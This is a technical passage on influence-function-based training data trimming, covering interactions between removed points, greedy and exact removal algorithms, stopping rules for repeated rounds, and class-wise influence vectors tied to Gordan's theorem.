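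Rubinstein and Hopkins, who proposed the correction, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training points from five data sets of images, sounds and emails. The ordinary scores usually underestimated the effect of removal on logistic regression, while the corrected ones were mostly close to it. On photographs of cats and dogs, the ordinary scores ranked the removed groups in the wrong order. The two kinds of score agreed when the points far outnumbered the features or when the penalty on large parameters was strong. The corrected scores of individual points are still added up, so they cannot account for interactions between points.

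### Amplification

Suppose we fit a line through the origin, whose only parameter is its slope, to four training points. Two are good points with $x=1$ and $y=0$, and two are identical bad points with $x=2$ and $y=2$. The fitted slope is 0.8. Removing one bad point lowers it to 0.667, a change of 0.133. Removing both lowers it to 0, a change of 0.8, whereas the sum of the two single removals predicts a change of only 0.267.

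In this model, a point's leverage is its share of the sum of the squared $x$ values, so each bad point has a leverage of 0.4. If one goes, the other still holds the line up. If both go, the line depends entirely on the two good points, which had only 20% of the total leverage before. For $c$ identical copies with leverage $h$ each, Hu and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of removing one}}=\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}.$$

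With $c=2$ and $h=0.4$, the ratio is $1.2/0.2=6$, whereas adding the single effects would give 2. The ratio is always greater than $c$ and grows without limit as $h$ approaches $1/c$. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. It also occurs, though less exactly, with clusters of similar points.

The general formula shows what each approximation leaves out. For a removed set $S$, the coefficients change by

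$$\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{-S}=(X^\top X)^{-1}X_S^\top\,(I-H_S)^{-1}\,r_S,$$

where $X_S$ and $r_S$ are the inputs and residuals of the removed points. The small matrix $H_S$ has their leverages on its diagonal. Its other entries are cross-leverages, which measure how strongly the label of one point pulls the fit at another. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) gives an equivalent formula that also covers regression with a penalty on large coefficients. The table applies the approximations to the two bad points.

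| What replaces $(I-H_S)^{-1}$ | Resulting estimate | Predicted change in slope |
|---|---|---|
| $I$ | Sum of influence-function estimates | 0.160 |
| Inverse of the diagonal of $I-H_S$ | Sum of exact single removals | 0.267 |
| $I+H_S$ | Second-order estimate | 0.288 |
| Nothing, the full inverse stays | Exact effect | 0.800 |

Hu and colleagues suggest second-order estimates for clusters because these estimates include interactions between pairs of points. They hardly help here, because the full inverse is the infinite sum $I+H_S+H_S^2+\dots$, and when a cluster has most of the leverage, the terms shrink too slowly for the first two to approximate the sum well.

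These figures are for the slope. The validation loss is also curved, which adds the error already seen in the example with six numbers.

### Cancellation

Points can also interact in the opposite way, so that removing a second harmful-looking point undoes part of the gain from removing the first. Suppose we fit a line with an intercept to five training points at $x=-2,-1,0,1,2$, with labels $1,0,0,0,2$. The only validation point is at $x=0.5$, with label $-0.3$.

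| Removed | Prediction at $x=0.5$ | Squared validation error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Left end point | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Right end point | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| Both end points | 0.00 | 0.09 |

Removing either end point alone lowers the error, so both are harmful. But removing both leaves a higher error than removing only the right one. With all five points, the left end point raises the prediction at 0.5. Once the right end point is removed, the line slopes downward, and the high label at the left end makes it slope more steeply. The left end point is now helpful because it lowers the prediction at 0.5, bringing it closer to the validation label.

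Cancellation depends on the cross-leverage between the two points. Hu and colleagues consider a setting where all but two training labels lie exactly on the true line. They prove that if those two points have any nonzero cross-leverage, some choice of errors in their labels causes cancellation. Removing the two points ranked highest by exact single effects is then worse than removing only the best single point, so more accurate scores would not solve the problem.

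### Masking and swamping

Statisticians have long known both problems from outlier detection. Masking means that one outlier hides another, and swamping means that outliers make a good point look bad. The identical bad points are an example of masking, since each seems fairly harmless while the other is present. They also cause swamping if one judges points by their residuals, because the fitted line misses each good point by 0.8 and each bad one by only 0.4. In the cancellation example, the right end point swamps the left one, which stops looking harmful once the right one is removed. The terms apply only loosely here, because the older work was about finding points that are unusual in general, whereas trimming removes points that harm a particular validation loss.

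Masking can occur even when the points are not exact copies of each other. Huang and colleagues took 1,000 points around a line with a slope of −1 and added a loose group of ten points far to the right, which changed the overall slope to +0.52. Removing those ten would have brought it back to −0.99. Selecting points with influence functions, or with sums of exact single removals, gave a mixture of outliers and ordinary points instead, and the slope stayed positive after refitting.

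Real data gave similar results. In a data set of 65,539 measurements from the mouse brain, removing 172 points changed the slope between the activity of two genes from 0.536 to −0.003. Both additive methods failed to make the slope negative even when they could remove 656 points. In a sample of 340 house sales, the estimated effect of pool area on price depended on three houses, and both methods failed to find those three. These results show that summed scores can miss a small, decisive group in ordinary data, but not how common such failures are, because Huang and colleagues looked for cases like these.

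### Removing one point at a time

An obvious remedy is to recompute the scores after each removal. The adaptive greedy algorithm has three steps:

1. Fit the model to the current data and score every point.
2. Remove the point with the largest effect in the desired direction.
3. Repeat until the budget runs out or no remaining point has an effect in that direction.

Belsley, Kuh and Welsch suggested removing outliers in this stepwise way in a 1980 textbook, and Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma applied it to influential sets in 2021. For cancellation, Hu and colleagues proved that in their setting with two wrong labels, the algorithm finds the best pair if the point with the largest single effect belongs to that pair. In the five-point example, it would remove the right-hand end point, refit, and find that the left-hand one is now helpful. The proof covers only pairs, and Hu and colleagues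 point out that it is unclear how to even define cancellation for larger sets.

The algorithm provably fails on some clusters because it cannot put back a point it has removed. In the four-point example, changing the label of one good point from 0 to 1.4 raises the slope to 0.94. Removing this point lowers the slope to 0.889, while removing one of the two identical bad points lowers it only to 0.90. With a budget of two, the algorithm therefore removes the relabeled point first, then one bad point, and ends at 0.80. Removing both bad points would have lowered the slope to 0.70. With a budget of three, the algorithm would remove all three points and reach 0, so the wrong first choice matters here only because the budget runs out partway through the cluster. This failure may be less serious for trimming than the theorem suggests, since the exact number of removals is rarely important there.

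Hu and colleagues compared the adaptive algorithm with removing all the top-scoring points at once. They used linear regression on Concrete (1,030 measurements of concrete strength), logistic regression on Waveform (3,254 examples from two classes), and a small neural network on 5,000 MNIST digits. For each of 50 test points, they looked for the training points whose removal would most change the model's output on that test point. They removed up to 100 training points on Concrete and Waveform and up to 50 on MNIST. The adaptive algorithm had a larger average effect on all three data sets at every number of removals, and it also had the larger effect on more of the individual test points.

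That is good evidence that rescoring finds more influential sets. It is weaker evidence for trimming, because Hu and colleagues measured how far the output on a chosen point moved, not whether the model became more accurate on other data. They also had to shorten the neural network experiment by removing five points per step and continuing training from the previous parameters, which took 8 passes through the data instead of 30. The experiment still took about 28 hours.

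Linear regression is much faster to refit. With 75,000 simulated points and 50 features, Huang and colleagues needed 0.03 seconds to choose 1% of the points by influence functions, and about 75 seconds to choose them one at a time by the exact effect of removing each point. Only the slower method passed all their tests, although they constructed artificial data on which it fails.

### Finding the most influential set exactly

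Trying every set is hopeless. According to Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, checking every way to remove 10 points out of 100 would take about 200 days at a microsecond per set. They found a way around this for a single regression coefficient. If the model is a line through the origin, removing the set $S$ lowers the slope by exactly

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in S}x_i r_i}{\sum_{i\notin S}x_i^2}.$$

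A set can have a large effect because the sum on top is large or because it leaves little below. The algorithm finds the best balance for a set of $k$ points by adjusting a number $\eta$, which starts at zero:

1. Compute $x_i r_i+\eta\,x_i^2$ for every point and select the $k$ largest values.
2. Compute the exact effect of removing the selected points, and make this the new $\eta$.
3. Repeat until the selection stays the same.

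With $\eta=0$, the algorithm ranks points in the same order as the influence function. In the modified four-point example, the values for $k=2$ are 0.46 for the point with label 1.4, 0.24 for each bad point and −0.94 for the good one. The algorithm selects the point with label 1.4 and one bad point, whose removal lowers the slope by 0.14. With $\eta=0.14$, the values rise to 0.80 for each bad point and 0.60 for the point with label 1.4, so the algorithm selects both bad points, whose removal lowers the slope by 0.24. Another pass selects the same pair, and Konrad and Kuschnig prove that the final set is always the best one of its size.

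Selecting 100,000 points out of a million took less than 0.2 seconds, and no run in that benchmark needed more than six passes. In small simulated data sets, the result always matched that of an exhaustive search, while greedy removal sometimes missed the best set. On real data, greedy removal usually came close to the largest possible effect, even when it chose different points. One exception was a microcredit trial in Mongolia, where an early greedy choice prevented the algorithm from finding the best sets, and it fell further short of the largest possible effect as it removed more households.

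The formula covers one coefficient in a linear model, after accounting for any other features. A validation loss is a nonlinear function of all the parameters, so the formula does not yet give an exact method for trimming a classifier's training data.

### Batch size and near-duplicates

The error from adding up scores grows faster than the effect of the removal. *When unlearning is free* (Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) adapts earlier proofs to show that, for a strictly convex loss and a small enough removed share, the error is at most a constant times the square of that share. The effect usually grows in proportion to the share. Removing 10% of the data instead of 1% therefore makes the effect about ten times as large but can make the error a hundred times as large. If the constant stays the same, removing the 10% in ten batches of 1%, and refitting and rescoring between batches,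 would produce about a tenth of the total error of removing it all at once.

The result does not give a safe batch size, because the constant depends on the data and is large if a removal leaves little curvature in some direction. Hu and colleagues' test on artificial data suggests that clusters matter more than the percentage of points removed. Among 1,000 points, they placed two clusters of 50 that pulled the fit in opposite directions. Removing points all at once worked about as well as removing them one by one up to 50 points, but clearly worse beyond that, because removing one whole cluster changes which of the remaining points matter.

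The sizes of such clusters are unknown in practice, so it is sensible to start with small batches and compare the summed scores with the actual change in validation loss after retraining. A large gap means the scores are unreliable at that batch size, whether because of interactions or the loss's curvature. Retraining a linear or logistic regression is often fast enough to remove one or a few points at a time. Deep networks need larger batches, which is one reason to trim in repeated rounds.

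Smaller batches do not fully solve the problem of near-duplicates, because a duplicated error may never score badly enough for removal to begin. In the original four-point example, the influence function estimates that removing one of the two copies of the bad point would lower the slope by 0.08. If the data had contained only one copy, the estimate would have been 0.22. The second copy makes the model worse, yet the two estimates add up to only 0.16. Exact copies also keep each other's leverage low, because each of $c$ copies must have a leverage below $1/c$ as long as the other data still determine the fit. It therefore makes sense to look for near-duplicates before scoring, treat each group as a single candidate for removal, and test each suspicious group with one retraining run.

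Helpful near-duplicates carry the opposite risk. Each looks dispensable because the others provide the same information, so removing a large batch can eliminate all of them. *Data Pruning* (Freese and Theunissen, 2026) reports a similar effect, using two scores that measure how hard an example is to learn. On correctly labeled data, removing about 90% of its MNIST training images, easiest first, barely reduced accuracy. With even fewer images left, however, models trained on the hardest images did worse than models trained on either a random selection or the easiest images. The easy images were redundant only while many of them remained. Trimming removes far less data, but it can still remove every point in a small group of similar ones, so it is safer to keep at least one correctly labeled example from each group.

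## What happens when the model is retrained and scored again

After a round of trimming, a practitioner can score the remaining points with the retrained model, remove the worst ones and retrain again. Each round needs new scores because retraining changes the parameters, which changes the gradients and the Hessian used to compute the scores.

Rescoring the retrained model can reveal harmful points that the old scores missed. In the earlier example with two identical bad points, each copy hid part of the other's influence until one was removed. But rescoring does not bring back a good point that an earlier round removed by mistake, so repeated removal can still fail to find the best set to remove.

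### Three rounds on 70 wrong labels

Nahin and colleagues demonstrate the loop on artificial data. They drew 300 blue and 300 orange points in a plane, in two groups that a straight line can separate, and then flipped the labels of 50 random blue points and 20 random orange ones. They ran three rounds of the four steps described earlier with logistic regression, removing only points with negative scores for both classes.

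The first round removed the mislabeled examples farthest from the model's decision boundary, and later rounds removed those closer to it. Accuracy rose every round, and after three rounds no mislabeled examples were left.

This order follows from the gradient of logistic regression, which is the prediction error times the features. Far from the border, the model gives the true class a probability close to 1, so a flipped label produces an error close to 1. Near the border, the model gives both classes a probability of about one half, so a flipped label produces an error of only about 0.5 and is harder to detect. Removing the worst labels makes the model's predictions more confident near the border too, so the remaining wrong labels produce larger errors.

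This is a single demonstration on two-dimensional data, with a model that suits the data perfectly, only one kind of error, and no comparison with random removal. Nahin and colleagues knew which labels they had flipped, so they could confirm that none were left, which is impossible with most real data. The clean data also helped, because once a straight line separates the classes completely, logistic regression can bring its training loss arbitrarily close to zero by enlarging its weights, and the gradients and scores shrink toward zero too. Real classes usually overlap, so their scores do not shrink this way when the errors are gone.

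### A second round that overshoots

The example with six numbers shows what can happen if the loop continues after the only error is gone. The validation point is 1.02, and each round removes every point with a negative score.

| Round | Training points | Fit | Validation loss | Points with negative scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.1152 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.0002 | 0.6, 0.8 |
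| 3 | 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.0162 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.0, 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.0032 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0002 | none |

The overshoot described earlier happens in round 2. The fit is only 0.02 too low and no score is below −0.0016, but removing both points raises the fit by 0.2, ten times as much as needed.

Let $g$ be the gap between the fit and the validation point, and $d$ the distance that a removal moves the fit toward that point. The loss then changes by

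$$\tfrac12(g-d)^2-\tfrac12 g^2=-g\,d+\tfrac12 d^2.$$

The influence score estimates only the first term, the gain. The second term is always a loss, and it outweighs the gain when $d$ is more than twice $g$. In round 1, $g$ was 0.48 and $d$ was 0.5, so the removal helped. In round 2, $g$ was 0.02 and $d$ was 0.2, so the removal hurt. A successful round shrinks the gap, but deleting a point still moves the fit about as far as before, so overshooting becomes more likely as the model improves.

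"Repeat until no score is negative" is therefore a poor stopping rule. Here it discards four good points and ends with one training point and the same validation loss as after round 1. Since the scores add up to zero at an unpenalized minimum, the loop can stop only when every score is exactly zero, which is unlikely on real data while many points remain. Nahin and colleagues remove a point only if its scores are negative for every class, which can end the loop sooner because many points help one class and harm another.

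### When to stop

The most direct safeguard is to compare the new model with the previous one on held-out data after each round. If the loss has risen, the practitioner restores the points removed in that round and stops. In the example, this undoes round 2 and keeps all five good points, though one training run is wasted. With neural networks, the difference between two runs may be noise, so each comparison needs several random seeds.

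Before retraining, one can test a removal with less compute by calculating the validation loss at the parameters the influence function predicts. In round 1, the predicted fit is 1.083 and the loss is 0.002, far below the current 0.1152, so the removal is worth trying. In round 2, the predicted fit is 1.12 and the loss is 0.005, which is 25 times the current loss. This check includes the curvature of the validation loss, which the scores leave out, but it still relies on the predicted parameter movement, so it is much less useful for deep networks.

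A minimum score size would also have worked here, because any cutoff between 0.0016 and 0.2 removes only 4.0. Real scores rarely have such a clear gap, but the practitioner can base the cutoff on noise instead. Each score is an average over the validation examples, so it has a standard error, and the cutoff can be set at two standard errors below zero. Even then, about 2% of the points with a true score of zero would be removed by chance, which is more than 1,000 in a data set of 50,000.

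A budget per round limits the damage from one bad round but does not end the loop. With a budget of one, round 2 would remove only 0.6, and the loss would still rise to 0.0032. A budget for the whole loop does end it, but the user needs some idea of how much of the data is bad to set one. *CHEF* (Wu, Weimer and Davidson, 2021) combines several of these rules in a system for correcting labels. The user sets a total budget and a smaller batch size, and the loop ends when the budget runs out or the model reaches a target performance.

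### Overfitting the validation set

If the validation point had been 0.98 instead of 1.02, the large error, 4.0, would still have had the only negative score in round 1. But in round 2, 1.2 and 1.4 would have had negative scores instead of 0.6 and 0.8. The choice of points to remove in round 2 therefore depends entirely on a difference of 0.04 in one validation value.

The same problem occurs with larger validation sets. If $n$ correct training numbers and $m$ validation numbers come from the same distribution with variance $s^2$, the average squared error in estimating the true mean is $s^2/n$ for the training mean and $s^2/m$ for the validation mean. A loop that removes training points until the fit equals the validation mean replaces the first error with the second. With 10,000 training points and 500 validation points, the average squared error becomes 20 times as large, even though the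 validation loss has fallen.

One round may stop well short of overfitting the validation set, but further rounds with the same set keep fitting the model to that set's quirks. The validation loss then becomes a less reliable measure of progress with each round. In Kong and colleagues' relabeling experiment, the loss was five times as high on the test set as on 100 validation images, which shows how large the gap can get even without many rounds.

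Using a fresh validation set for each round avoids this reuse but requires a lot of data. Dividing 5,000 examples among five rounds leaves 1,000 for each, which makes the random error in the scores about 2.2 times as large. A practical compromise is to keep one scoring set throughout and use separate data to decide when to stop, as when choosing the budget. The stopping set stays reliable for more rounds because each round uses it for only one comparison, while the scoring set affects the decision about every training point.

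Removing examples with a probability based on their scores, instead of using a fixed cutoff, can also help. Wang and colleagues describe a fixed cutoff at zero as "overly confident" about the data used for scoring. They study the worst loss a model could have on any data distribution within a certain distance of the original, and prove a bound on how quickly this loss can change as the scores change. The bound is proportional to the steepest slope of the curve that turns scores into removal probabilities. A fixed cutoff jumps from "keep" to "remove" at zero, so its slope there is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. This does not prove that a cutoff will fail, but it is a reason to treat scores near zero cautiously.

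### Losing rare but correct examples

Repeated removal can also gradually shrink small groups in the training data. Suppose that 20 training images show a rare breed of dog and the validation set contains none. If the loop removes a few of these images because their scores are slightly negative, the retrained model fits the remaining ones less well. Their gradients grow, and in the next round they may look more like errors. The validation loss cannot measure this damage because no validation image shows the breed.

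Carlini, Papernot and colleagues found a related pattern in their privacy study, *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022). They attacked image classifiers by guessing whether a given image was in the training set, which is easiest for images the model has memorized. Most of these are atypical, and some are mislabeled. They then removed the 5,000 images most vulnerable to the attack from the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, trained new models and attacked them again.

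On the full data, the attack correctly identified 1.5% of the training images while wrongly flagging 0.01% of the others. These results implied that removing the 5,000 most vulnerable images would lower the identification rate to 0.1%. After retraining without them, the rate was 0.6%, because images that had been safe were now vulnerable. Removing 5,000 random images left the attack about as successful as before, so the smaller data set does not explain the result. Measurement noise does not explain it either, because two independent sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most vulnerable images. Removing the images in smaller steps and rescoring between steps did not change the findings much.

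Memorization is closely related to self-influence, so a loop that removes points with high self-influence "until none are left" probably has no natural end either. Each round can turn ordinary points into the new outliers. Accuracy in these experiments, which also covered CIFAR-100, fell by at most two percentage points, and part of that drop may come from having 10% less data. The drop could be larger for rare kinds of image than the average suggests. Signed influence scores may behave differently because they depend on validation data, but it is still sensible to count how many points each round removes from every class and known subgroup.

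### Trimming by loss instead

Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, use a loop that needs neither influence scores nor validation data:

1. Train a model on all the data.
2. Compute the loss on every training point and select a fixed share $\alpha$ with the lowest losses.
3. Retrain on the selected points.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, selecting from the full data set each time.

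A point left out in one round can return in the next, so early mistakes are reversible. Because the share is fixed, the loop also doesn't remove more data each round. With the six numbers and a share of five sixths, the first selection leaves out 4.0 and the fit moves to 1.0. At this fit, 4.0 still has the largest loss, so later selections are the same. With a share of four sixths, the loop also leaves out 0.6 and settles at 1.1. The validation loss is then 0.0032 instead of 0.0002, so too small a share does some harm, but the harm doesn't grow from round to round.

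Shen and Sanghavi prove that the loop approaches the true parameters $\theta^\star$ of a linear model. For arbitrary errors in the outputs, their result says roughly that

$$\lVert\theta_{t+1}-\theta^\star\rVert\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\lVert\theta_t-\theta^\star\rVert+C\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the ordinary noise in the correct outputs and $C$ depends on the data. Without that noise, each round at least halves the distance to the true parameters, so ten rounds reduce it to less than a thousandth. The proof has several conditions:

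- The errors affect only the outputs, such as labels, and not the features.
- The share of correct points is above a certain threshold, and the share the loop keeps is smaller than the share of correct points.
- Every large enough subset of the data still determines all the parameters well.
- The number of points is at least on the order of $d\log d$, where $d$ is the number of features.

Even under these conditions, the noise term does not vanish as the data set grows, so more data does not guarantee an exact answer. Experiments with 100 features confirmed this. The proof also uses squared loss. It extends to curved models only if their slope never gets close to zero, which rules out logistic regression, with its S-shaped curve. The evidence for neural networks comes only from experiments.

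In one of these, Shen and Sanghavi trained a small convolutional network on 5% of MNIST, with systematic label errors: all mislabeled images of a given digit had the same wrong label. They kept a share of the data five percentage points below the true share of correct labels, and in a separate test, 15 points below. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Correct labels | No removal | One round | Five rounds | Five rounds, share 15 points too low | Training on correct labels only |
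|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66.7 | 74.3 | 85.0 | 79.8 | 92.4 |
| 70% | 80.7 | 84.1 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 92.8 |
| 80% | 89.9 | 91.4 | 91.9 | 89.1 | 92.9 |
| 90% | 92.4 | 92.6 | 92.7 | 90.6 | 93.2 |

With 40% of the labels wrong, rounds two to five raised accuracy by almost 11 percentage points beyond the gain from the first round. With 10% wrong, they added less than 0.1 points, and removing too much data made the network worse than removing none. Random errors in 10% of the labels did so little harm that removing even a well-chosen share of the data lowered accuracy slightly, from 92.50% to 92.43%. Repeated removal is therefore most useful for very noisy data. However, Shen and Sanghavi knew the true share of correct labels, while someone with real data would have to estimate it or try several values.

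Another experiment shows the benefit of letting removed points return. Shen and Sanghavi trained an image generator on a mixture of 80% handwritten digits and 20% pictures of clothing, and tried to keep only the digits. The share of digits fell to 76.8% after the first round, then rose to 92.0%, 96.1%, 99.7% and finally 100%. Permanently deleting the images rejected in the first round would have lost the digits among them.

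Trimming by loss uses no validation data, so it cannot overfit a validation set. But like other methods that use no validation data, it cannot detect a well-fitted point that harms performance on the intended data. It also tends to drop correct examples that are hard to fit.

### Repeated rounds on real data

Loss-based loops can fail badly when errors dominate one part of the data. *Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0* (2020) presents Rain, a system that starts from a complaint about a database query. In one test, a logistic regression predicted whether records in two publication databases described the same paper. The query counted the matches, and the complaint gave the correct count. Rain scored every training record by its influence on the squared gap between the expected and correct counts, deleted the ten worst, retrained and repeated.

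With half of the "match" labels flipped, Rain scored 0.99 out of 1 for finding the flipped records. Ranking by training loss scored 0.35 and self-influence scored 0.30, although both methods also retrained after every ten removals. The wrong labels were a small share of the total but half of one class, enough for the model to start learning the errors as a pattern. Rain did much worse on a set of company emails in which a crude rule had labeled every message containing a certain word as spam, scoring 0.12 for one word and 0.40 for another.

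Rain's success also depends on the complaint. In a test on handwritten digits, a complaint that specified only part of the necessary correction worked well for about 150 removals. By then the count matched the complaint, and Rain became worse at finding the remaining errors. Influence scores similarly stop giving a clear indication of which examples to remove as the validation gradient approaches zero. The experiments measured how many planted errors Rain found, so they do not show whether the models' general accuracy leveled off or fell.

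In *CHEF*, Wu and colleagues measured model performance after correcting labels instead of deleting points. They fitted logistic regressions to features that pretrained networks extracted from chest X-rays, eye scans, fashion photographs, factual statements and tweets. Their version of the influence score estimates the effect of replacing a doubtful label and also suggests the new one. Making 100 corrections in ten rounds of ten gave hardly better results than making them all in one round. The largest difference on any of the six data sets was 0.002 in F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

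The number of rounds mattered more with 1,000 corrections:

| Rounds | Corrections per round | F1 on tweets | F1 on fashion photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.651 | 0.661 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.867 | 0.694 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.893 | 0.699 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.894 | 0.699 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.915 | 0.704 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.911 | 0.707 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.905 | 0.709 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.906 | 0.708 |

Most of the improvement comes from making the corrections, and splitting them into more than about ten rounds adds little. Wu and colleagues recommend batches of 10% of the total budget. The decline on tweets after ten rounds is too small to be meaningful, because the test set had only 37 tweets, each 2.7% of the total, and the validation set was equally small. The differences on the fashion data are also uncertain, because each set had only 146 photographs.

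More rounds can also increase the harm from an unsuitable score. Wu and colleagues also used the ordinary deletion score to choose which tweets people should relabel, in a variant that gave corrected and uncorrected labels equal weight. F1 fell from 0.703 to 0.685 with one round of 100 corrections, and to 0.585 with ten rounds of ten. On the other five data sets, this score changed F1 by less than 0.001. The failure may have occurred because the deletion score does not estimate the effect of a new label. The test set had only 37 tweets, so the result is weak evidence of a general problem.

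Nahin and colleagues report two consecutive rounds of reweighting on CIFAR-10, each lasting one pass through the training data. Average accuracy over the ten classes rose from 67.2% to 74.7% in the first round and to 75.1% in the second. Ordinary training from the same starting point gave 65.5% and then 68.3%, so the advantage of reweighting shrank from 9.2 to 6.8 percentage points. Nearly all of the improvement from reweighting came in the first round, but two rounds are too few to show where the gains would end.

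### The cost of each round

A loop of $R$ rounds takes $R+1$ training runs and $R$ rounds of scoring, because each retrained model is also the starting point for the next round. Using extra seeds to check the results multiplies the number of training runs. This is usually practical for linear models. In *CHEF*, scoring all the remaining points took from 33 seconds for about 11,600 tweets to 151 seconds for about 78,500 X-rays.

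Most scores change little from one round to the next, so not all of them need to be recomputed. Wu and colleagues store every point's gradients from the first model and calculate how much each score can have changed from how far the parameters moved. They then recompute scores only for points that could still be among the worst. This cut the scoring time to between 1.4 and 18 seconds and always selected the same points as rescoring everything. A similar method uses stored gradients to update the model up to 7.5 times as fast as retraining. Both methods require a strictly bowl-shaped loss, so they do not carry over to deep networks.

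Self-influence takes much longer to compute than a score based on a validation loss or a complaint, because it needs a separate multiplication by the inverse Hessian for every point. In the test with publication records, self-influence took 46 seconds per round, and on the emails the whole loop took two days.

Retraining a deep network usually takes more compute than any other step. Shen and Sanghavi ran eight rounds on CIFAR-10 and reduced the compute for the first four by stopping training early, before the network could memorize the wrong labels.

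## How to tell whether a classifier has reached its performance ceiling

When accuracy stops rising during repeated trimming, weighting the same training data differently might still help. Overall accuracy can't settle this, because it averages over classes and can stay flat even when accuracy on individual classes changes by several points. When Nahin and colleagues trained ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10, average accuracy rose from 81.0% to 82.2% between the 15th and 16th passes through the data. Accuracy rose by 9.6 percentage points on cats and 9.0 on birds, but fell by 3.6 on dogs, 4.8 on horses and 5.3 on trucks.

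Nahin and colleagues ask whether a different weighting of the training data could achieve a Pareto improvement, meaning better performance on at least one class and worse performance on none. If no weighting can, the classifier has reached its ceiling for that data, and any further gain on one class worsens performance on another.

### One score for each class

To answer this, they split the validation set by class and score every training point against each part. With $V_k$ for the validation examples of class $k$, the score of training point $z_i$ for that class is

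$$s_{ik}=\frac1n\,\nabla L(V_k,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

This is the ordinary influence score with one class's validation loss in place of the overall loss. The list $(s_{i1},\dots,s_{iK})$ is the point's category-wise influence vector. Each extra class adds little computation, since it needs one more multiplication by the inverse Hessian and one more dot product per training point.

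With two classes, each training point is a dot on a chart, and the signs of its two scores determine which region it falls in.

| Score for class 1 | Score for class 2 | Estimated effect of removing the point |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Both classes get worse |
| Negative | Negative | Both classes get better |
| Positive | Negative | Class 1 gets worse, class 2 gets better |
| Negative | Positive | Class 1 gets better, class 2 gets worse |

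The overall score is the average of the vector's entries, weighted by each class's share of the validation set. A point with scores of +0.003 and −0.003 for two equally common classes has an overall score of zero, even though removing it would noticeably improve the model's performance on one class and worsen it on the other.

### Single points, combinations and the line

If there are points in the first two regions, the classifier has room to improve. Removing points that harm both classes, or giving more weight to points that help both, should improve performance on both classes.

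If every point helps one class and harms the other, a combination of points may still help both. Suppose a training set has four points with these scores, in thousandths:

| Point | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −3 |
| B | −3 | 2 |
| C | −1 | 3 |
| D | 2 | −2 |

No point harms both classes, but the scores of A and B sum to −1 for each class, so slightly reducing the weight of both points should lower both losses. This stops working only when the ratio between a point's effects on the two classes is the same for every point. If A were (2, −2) and B were (−3, 3), any combination of changes to their weights would help one class exactly as much as it harmed the other. Nahin and colleagues therefore place the ceiling where all the vectors lie close to the line $y=-x$.

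### The general condition

The line $y=-x$ is a special case of a condition that applies to any number of classes. Let $x_i$ be the share of its weight that training point $i$ loses, negative if the point gains weight. The scores predict that the loss of class $k$ changes by $\sum_i x_i s_{ik}$. A joint gain is a choice of $x$ that makes this sum negative for every class.

A theorem that Paul Gordan published in 1873 covers exactly this kind of problem. Border (2020), in *Inequalities and alternatives*, states it for a general matrix. If the matrix has one row per class, one column per training point and $-s_{ik}$ as its entries, the theorem becomes a choice between two statements, exactly one of which is true:

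- Some reweighting $x$ lowers the predicted loss of every class.
- Some class weights $p_1,\dots,p_K$, none negative and not all zero, make the weighted score of every training point zero:

$$\sum_{k=1}^K p_k\,s_{ik}=0\quad\text{for every } i.$$

They can't both be true. If such class weights exist, the weighted sum of the classes' predicted changes is $\sum_i x_i\sum_k p_k s_{ik}$, which is zero for any reweighting. That sum couldn't be zero if every change were negative.

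The other half of the proof is geometric. The changes that reweighting can produce form a flat surface through the origin, because adding, scaling or reversing them gives other changes that reweighting can produce. If this surface never enters the region where every class gains, a hyperplane (a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, such as a line in a plane) can separate the two. The direction perpendicular to this hyperplane gives the class weights. None of the weights can be negative, because a negative weight would make the hyperplane cut through the region where every class gains.

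With two classes, the condition is $p_1 s_{i1}+p_2 s_{i2}=0$, a line through the origin with slope $-p_1/p_2$. Equal class weights give $y=-x$, but any other downward-sloping line through the origin also indicates a ceiling, as does either axis. Suppose a bank deliberately gives each fraud case triple weight in training, and the trained model minimizes the same weighted loss on the validation set. If each class's loss is a total over its examples, then every training point satisfies $s_{i1}+3s_{i2}=0$, where class 2 is fraud. The slope is −1/3, and no small reweighting helps both classes. Someone who checked only for $y=-x$ would wrongly conclude that the model could still improve.

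The slope also depends on whether one totals or averages the losses in each class. If the classes are equally common, as in Nahin and colleagues' artificial data, both methods give the same slope. If class 1 is nine times as common as class 2, a converged model that gives the line $y=-x$ with totals gives $y=-9x$ with averages.

Gordan's theorem is about improving every class, whereas a Pareto improvement needs only one class to improve and none to get worse. By Stiemke's 1915 theorem, which is also in Border's notes, no Pareto improvement exists exactly when Gordan's condition can be met with class weights that are all positive. For example, if every vector has a zero for class 2, the class weights (0, 1) satisfy Gordan's condition, so the two classes can't both improve, but class 1 can still improve without making class 2 worse.

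The other variation allows weights to go down but not up, as in removal. Ville's theorem then gives a weaker requirement for the ceiling: some class weights must make every point's weighted score zero or positive. At an unpenalized minimum of the training loss, however, each class's scores sum to zero over the training points, for the same reason the overall scores do. Nonnegative numbers can sum to zero only if they are all zero, so Ville's condition is the same as Gordan's here. Only the points' relative weights affect such a model, so lowering some weights is equivalent to raising the rest. Li and Liu, who reweight data for fairness, likewise saw no obvious benefit from also allowing higher weights.

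### Why a converged model is usually close to the condition

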